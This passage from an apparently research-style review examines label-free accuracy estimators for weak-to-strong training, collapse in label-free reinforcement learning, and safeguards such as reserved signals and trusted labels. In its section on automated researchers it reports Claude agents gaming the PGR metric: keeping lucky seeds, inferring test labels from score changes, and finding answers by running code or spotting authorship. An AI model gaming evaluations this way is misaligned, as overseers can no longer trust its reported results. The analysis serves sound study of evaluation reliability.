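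When Hu and colleagues instead ranked prompts for one language model, the regret without labels never exceeded 3 points. The prompts may have differed less in accuracy than the weakly supervised classifiers did, so this doesn't show that the vote was a better answer key.

Language models can also judge other models' answers. *UQ* (2025) used six judges, from the small o3-mini to a pipeline that ran the larger o3 several times, to rank five models on questions with known answers. The rankings varied greatly between judges and did not steadily improve as the judges got better. Only the strongest pipeline gave the true order. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason not to assume that an inaccurate judge will still rank models correctly.

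### Why the bias differs between methods

Training methods for weak-to-strong students differ in how many of the supervisor's errors the student copies, and most estimates count copied errors as correct answers. The table shows the resulting bias for students A and B.

| Illustration | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Bias for A | Bias for B | Difference in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the weak labels | 84% | 96% | 4 | 24 | 20 |
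| Agreement between seeds | 95% | 98% | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Consistent negation pairs | 94% | 98% | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| Average confidence after the confidence loss | 91% | 92% | 11 | 20 | 9 |

A is 8 points more accurate than B, but the difference in bias is larger in every row, so every estimate puts B first.

The training method, including the choice of soft or hard labels, also affects how sharp a student's probabilities are. Ranking students trained with different methods by confidence may therefore sort them mainly by their training labels and loss function.

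If the supervisor's mistakes were random, copying wouldn't spoil the ranking. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a random 30% of new questions, independently of the student. A student with accuracy $a$ then matches the weak labels on a share

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

of them. Students with accuracies of 80% and 72% would match on 62% and 58.8%. These are poor estimates of accuracy, but the order is right, and it would be right for any number of students. The match with the weak labels fails as a ranking because real supervisors make systematic mistakes that some students learn better than others.

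Benchmarks from domain adaptation may overstate how well the estimators rank students in weak-to-strong training, particularly checkpoints of one method. As a weak-to-strong student learns its supervisor's errors, its accuracy falls while its match with the weak labels, its seed agreement and often its confidence all rise. A late checkpoint can therefore score higher than an early one from the same run despite being less accurate. Domain adaptation largely avoids this problem because its labels are correct, even though they come from other data. Some validators, such as those that use source data, also have no exact counterpart in weak-to-strong training, so the sizes of the gaps don't transfer. The dependence on method seems likely to transfer, since an estimator that ranks the students of one method well may fail on those of another.

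### How many questions a ranking needs

Even with correct labels, it's hard to rank students whose accuracies are close. Suppose two students answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and differ on 10% of them. Count each question as $+1$ if only the first student is right, $-1$ if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy $\delta$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 - \delta^2}{1000}} \approx 0.01,$$

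or 1 point. If the first student is truly 1 point better, the labels will put the second one first about 16% of the time. An estimator that always gave the true order would then appear to make mistakes. For a gain of half a point, like the one that Wen and colleagues saw in production training, it would take 16,000 questions to bring the standard error down to half the gain.

Differences of this size are common. In one comparison from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the ceiling models were only 10 or 11 points more accurate than the supervisors. If eight training methods were spread evenly over a 10-point range, neighboring methods would be about 1.4 points apart. Each method's accuracy also varies with the random seed, so one run of each isn't enough to tell which is better.

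Chance agreement is also more likely when only a few methods are compared. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those orders have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with the true one. An estimator that ranked the methods at random would therefore reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. If a researcher tried eight independent random estimators, the chance that at least one would reach 0.9 would be 29%.

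### A direct test for weak-to-strong training

A brief search found no study that ranks weak-to-strong training methods with label-free estimators and compares that ranking with true accuracy. The closest work is by Charikar and colleagues, who used a rule to choose among eight supervisors. The rule ranks supervisors instead of methods, and it uses each supervisor's true error. On one molecular dataset, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. A random ranking would do as well about one time in 20.

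Xue and colleagues' metric ranks supervisors too. In their experiment with language models, they tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best result, which a user without labels couldn't have identified. When they varied the settings in their experiment on moral judgments, most combinations still gave a clear positive correlation.

A direct test could use existing methods and datasets:

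| Part of the test | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten, each with at least 4,000 labeled test questions that no student trains on |
| Supervisors | Three per task with equal accuracy: a small fine-tuned model, one with random errors and one whose errors follow a simple rule |
| Methods | Eight: hard labels, soft labels, early stopping, two versions of the confidence loss, only the supervisor's most confident labels, selective labels with P(IK), and reverse KL |
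| Seeds | Five per method |
| Estimators | Match with the weak labels, seed agreement, average and thresholded confidence, nuclear norm, ALine-D from easier questions, logical consistency and misfit |
| Baselines | A random choice, the method that did best on the other nine tasks, and 20, 50 or 100 trusted labels |
| Measures | Spearman correlation, selection regret and each estimator's bias for each method |

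This makes 1,200 students, so the researchers would probably have to use fairly small models. With 4,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two students that differ on 10% of them is half a percentage point.

The researchers should fix every estimator's settings before looking at the true labels. They should also calculate the correlation and regret separately for each task and supervisor, then average them, because pooling students from different tasks would let an estimator score well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Students that fail badly, such as one that answers at random, belong in a separate check. Although misfit might rank such a student first, most estimators would rank it last, which would raise their correlations without showing that they can rank serious candidates.

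The trusted-label baseline will be harder to beat if the labels go to questions on which the students disagree. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to choose which questions to label, starting from the models' consensus and allowing for correlated errors. An estimator that can't beat 20 well-chosen labels would be useful only where nobody can grade 20 questions.

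Comparing the three supervisors would show whether copying is the main cause of failure. If it is, agreement with the weak labels should rank students well when the supervisor's errors are random and badly when they follow a rule. If agreement ranks students badly in both cases, differences in copying can't be the whole explanation.

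## What happens when models are selected by these estimates

A user who ranks training methods will usually deploy the winner, but selecting a student by its estimated accuracy makes that estimate less reliable. The winner's estimate may be high by chance, and the winner is more likely than the other students to be one whose accuracy the estimator overestimates. If the user also trains students to score well on the estimator, that training can destroy any correlation the score had with accuracy.

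### Luck

Suppose 50 configurations of a training method produce equally accurate students, and each accuracy estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one isn't. The largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an average of

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

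where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is again the share of the distribution below $z$. For 50 draws this is 2.25, so the winner's estimate is too high by about 4.5 points on average.

| Illustration: number of configurations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| Average overestimate for the winner, in points | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

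The highest-scoring student's score tends to overstate its accuracy, even when the labels are correct. Scoring an 80% accurate student on 400 labeled questions gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. If all the students answer the same questions, their scores share some of this error, which makes the bias smaller.

Picking a student because of a lucky estimate loses no accuracy when the students are equally good. When they differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of 50 has an estimate 6.4 points above the average, and about half of that lead is real. The rest is bias, which a user can remove by estimating the winner's accuracy again on new questions.

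### Bias

Testing on new questions doesn't correct an estimator's systematic errors. Student B matches the weak labels on 96 of the 100 questions in the illustration and would match them on about 96 of the next 100.

Suppose the estimates and the true accuracies are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and the true accuracies have standard deviation $\tau$. Choosing the model with the highest of $n$ estimates then changes accuracy by $\rho\,\tau\,m_n$ on average, compared with choosing a model at random.

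| Illustration: accuracies with a standard deviation of 3 points | Best of 5 | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 | +1.7 | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Correlation of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | −1.7 | −3.4 | −4.9 |

A larger search therefore helps if the estimator ranks students well and does harm if it ranks them badly. In weak-to-strong training, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy could easily be negative, because most of the estimates can rise as a student copies more mistakes. A user who saved 50 checkpoints as a student changed from one like A to one like B would probably choose one of the last.

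A positive correlation between an estimate and accuracy among ordinary students doesn't guarantee that selecting by the estimate will work either. A large search is more likely to find unusual students, and the correlation may not hold for them. For example, the correlation between misfit and accuracy fails for a student that answers at random.

### Training on the signal

Unlike selection among existing students, training can produce new students that score higher than any of them. The clearest evidence of what happens then comes from reinforcement learning on problems with a definite answer. Usually, a language model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares their final answers with an answer key, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Label-free versions replace the key with a signal from the model itself. *TTRL* (2025), an early example, rewards each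 solution that reaches the most common answer among the model's own samples. Other methods reward either low entropy or self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word-by-word probabilities are from uniform.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect of the majority-vote reward on a single problem. Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The model that best balances the reward against the penalty gives this answer a new probability $p'$, where

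$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If each round doubles the odds, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%, whether or not it is correct. In practice each round of training goes only part of the way. He et al. state a theorem that $p$ approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising. These conditions aren't quite enough, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, but their experiments show the same tendency. When they used an entropy reward to train a model separately on each of 25 math problems, its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) makes a similar claim about the majority-vote reward.

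This sharpening can improve accuracy without correcting any majority answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 out of 100 problems. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time, and one wrong answer is more common than the right one. A single sampled answer is then right 44% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60%, the same as a majority vote before training. Agreement between samples rises to 100%, which overstates accuracy by 40 points.

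### Why the answers become uniform

Accuracy would stay at 60% in this example if each problem had its own model. But the same model answers every problem, and it can easily reach perfect agreement by giving them all the same answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) proves that a model that does this earns the full reward when the reward compares its answers to two versions of a question. The same policy also earns the full majority-vote reward, and a model can adopt it with complete confidence.

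*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how training can arrive at this policy. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it slightly more likely on others, and these small effects can reinforce one another. In its experiments, removing the part of the update shared across problems prevented collapse, and restoring that part brought collapse back. Collapse was worse with more training problems and with higher-entropy base models.

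A bonus for varied answers can help prevent a model from collapsing to a single answer if the bonus is large enough. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), training mostly drove a small Qwen model to answer all 64 ten-option questions with the same letter. In one set of runs that started from varied answers, every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times a predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times the threshold. In some cases, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse in a fresh model couldn't reverse it in a model that had already collapsed.

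Consistency training can fail in the same way. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to give the same answer to paraphrased questions about medical images. After one pass through the data, the model answered "Yes" to everything. Adding an accuracy term prevented this, but that term requires correct labels.

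Training on fixed weak labels partly protects students from this kind of collapse. If half of the weak labels are yes, a student that always outputs yes matches only half of them. But a student can still raise its score by copying more of the supervisor's mistakes, so it risks ending up like B.

### Gains and collapse in experiments

In several studies, label-free reinforcement learning ran long enough to show both the gains and the decline. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used majority votes as the reward. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) rewarded low entropy and self-certainty. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared majority votes with self-certainty on several models and subjects. He et al. tested five rewards on one small model.

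| Study and model | Reward | Gain | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak | After 400–600 steps on the hardest training set |
| Zhang and colleagues, general Qwen models | Entropy or self-certainty | Gains for about 20 steps | Eventually below the starting accuracy |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote | Early results as good as with correct answers | By about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings |
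| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B on science | Majority vote | Temporary gains | After 500 steps |

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the majority-vote reward used for training jumped just as accuracy on other problems fell, so the reward did not reveal the decline. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show that an early gain doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. The table gives their breakdown of one model's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

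| Answers from Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the required format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right, in the wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Right in total | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The model's score rose in the first 20 steps because it learned to format its answers, while the number of right answers hardly changed. (The paper gives the last total of right answers as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. The model used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where it reconsiders.

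In He and colleagues' experiments, the way a model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, because every extra word lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. A user who tracked only confidence would have seen an improvement in both cases.

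The model and the amount of data also matter. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting and that majority votes helped only models with extra training in math. After first being trained on worked solutions, a Llama model that had failed in their earlier tests did improve. In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. One stable run used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on other competition problems. The team suggests that small training sets change a model's behavior only locally.

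Short runs can therefore produce real gains. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports improvements of up to 12 points on competition math and graduate-level science after about an hour of computing on the same unlabeled questions used for testing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, and examines whether the errors from wrong votes share a component across a batch of problems. Errors without a shared component would tend to cancel out, much as random mistakes in weak labels do.

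All these experiments used small models, and most of the tasks had short, definite answers. The steps at which training collapsed are unlikely to carry over to other models, and a user can't easily predict them. He et al. propose comparing base models by how long they train before collapsing, and they say this requires no labels. But they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires knowing the correct answers.

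### Anthropic's automated researchers

The agents in Wen and colleagues' study also optimized label-free signals, but they used correct labels to decide which methods to keep. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods, each starting from a different research direction and sharing its findings and code with the rest. They worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Their main task was to train a student, starting from a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters, to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters.

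| Method | PGR on chat preferences |
|---|---|
| Best of the human-tuned baselines | 0.23 |
| Train on the weak labels that best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 |
| Estimate when the supervisor errs and adjust its labels | 0.78 |
| Tune the student for confidence and consistency | 0.93 |
| Best method found | 0.97 |

The method that reached 0.93 works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the strong model's activations with contrast-consistent search, and use the weak labels to decide which of its two answers means that the first response is better.
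2. Train the student for one pass on the weak labels, giving more weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree.
3. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move toward those that raise a label-free score on 200 unlabeled training examples.
4. Do this with 16 seeds and combine their predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in the third step rewards a student for being confident and for keeping its preference when the two responses swap places. If the student gives the first response a probability $p$ of being better, and gives whichever response comes first after the swap a probability $p'$, its score is

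$$\big(1 - |p - (1-p')|\big)\,|2p-1|.$$

| Illustration | $p$ | $p'$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain that the first response is better | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 50% to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers the better response with 90% confidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Always certain that the longer response is better | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A student that gives the same answer every time can't score well, which may be one reason the method didn't collapse. But a student that consistently follows a wrong rule can still get a perfect score. The method limits this risk by starting from the weak labels and making only small changes to the student's weights. The 0.93 shows that label-free signals can be part of a very good method, but Wen and colleagues don't report how much each step contributed, so we can't tell whether the signals alone would be enough.

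The agents exploited their unlimited access to PGR scores. Some tried many random seeds, kept the student with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also inferred the correct labels of individual test questions from changes in the score. In the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and bypassed the supervisor. In the coding task, agents found the correct labels by running the code, or guessed them from signs of which model had written it. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the team disqualified such entries.

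Luck in a single round of selection probably can't explain the gain. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 20 points, as in the illustration, and each score had an error of 2 points, the best of 50 equally good methods would gain about 0.22 in PGR from luck. The gain from 0.23 to 0.97 is more than three times that, although picking seeds over many generations could add more luck.

Better evidence comes from applying the methods to other tasks. The team allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues caution that on these two tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the datasets also did well on the OOD test questions. Testing on different questions from the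 same task may therefore not reveal a shortcut.

The team tried only one method in the production test on Claude Sonnet 4, and the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that adjusts the supervisor's labels, which had a PGR of 0.78. The team apparently didn't run this test on the two highest-scoring methods. It thinks the result may reflect the simple way it measured the model's preferences, so one failed transfer doesn't show that the methods can't work on larger models.

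Without the PGR scores, a user would have had to find another way to choose a method, its settings and when to stop. Researchers could test one alternative by giving agents a label-free score to search with, then measuring the true PGR once at the end. The agents would probably find ways to raise the score without improving accuracy, as they did with PGR. Gaming PGR at least requires getting more test questions right, whereas a student can raise a label-free score while getting more of them wrong.

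### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep one signal out of training and use it only for evaluation. After training with the auxiliary confidence loss, average confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, but a user could still test the student on negation pairs not used in training. The reserved signal has to differ in kind from the training signal, because training on one signal is likely to improve similar ones too. Zhang and colleagues show that rewarding self-certainty and rewarding low entropy have much the same effect, and He and colleagues extend the argument to majority votes.

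The variety of a student's answers across questions is a useful signal to reserve, because it falls sharply when the student starts giving the same answer to everything. It wouldn't expose student B, whose answers are as varied as its supervisor's. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking, for each problem, the share of samples that give the leading answer and how often the leading answer has recently changed. These measures might catch a wrong answer while its share is growing, but once it dominates the samples, they look the same as they would for a right answer.

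Combining signals works only if their biases differ. Suppose $k$ estimators have biases that vary equally from student to student, with correlation $r$ between any two. Averaging the estimators multiplies the standard deviation of the bias by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}.$$

Averaging four estimators halves the typical bias if their biases are unrelated, but reduces it by only 8% if the correlation between their biases is 0.8. For students A and B, averaging four estimates (match with the weak labels, seed agreement, consistency, and confidence after training with the confidence loss) gives 91% for A and 96% for B, so B still ranks first.

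Rephrasing the questions may make the votes a little more independent. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes on both original and rephrased questions, and reports that these votes stayed more accurate than those from plain majority voting on three Qwen models. A check from outside the model should share less of the model's bias. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular wrong answers before they earn a reward. This works where a program can check at least part of an answer, but programs often can't do that for tasks that people can't grade.

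Limiting the number of candidates reduces how much luck inflates the winner's estimate, but only slowly. In the earlier illustration, cutting the configurations from 1,000 to 50 lowers the average overestimate from 6.5 points to 4.5, and cutting them to five lowers it to 2.3. The count has to include every seed, checkpoint and abandoned variant the user scored. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could request scores stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten requests over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents used their requests more carefully.

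A user can also limit how far training optimizes the signal. Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majority answers, which they could identify without labels. Taking the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model also kept training stable, with similar accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the weak labels are already fixed, so the user would need another way to limit how much the strong model copies them, such as stopping early.

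The most dependable safeguard is a final check on trusted labels from the real task. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 170 labeled problems, 1% of their largest training set, were enough to choose a stopping point close to the best one for several other test sets. With 100 trusted labels, a user would measure student B's accuracy as 72%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to reject an estimate of 96%, but not to confirm a half-point gain.

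A user should choose one student before checking its accuracy on labeled examples. If the user instead scored 50 equally good students on the same 100 labels and kept the best, the winner's score could be about 9 points too high. The user should also decide beforehand what accuracy the student must reach and what to deploy if it fails, such as the supervisor or a student from a familiar training method. Testing another student after a failure requires a fresh set of labels, because reusing the old ones would again select students by their scores on the same labels.
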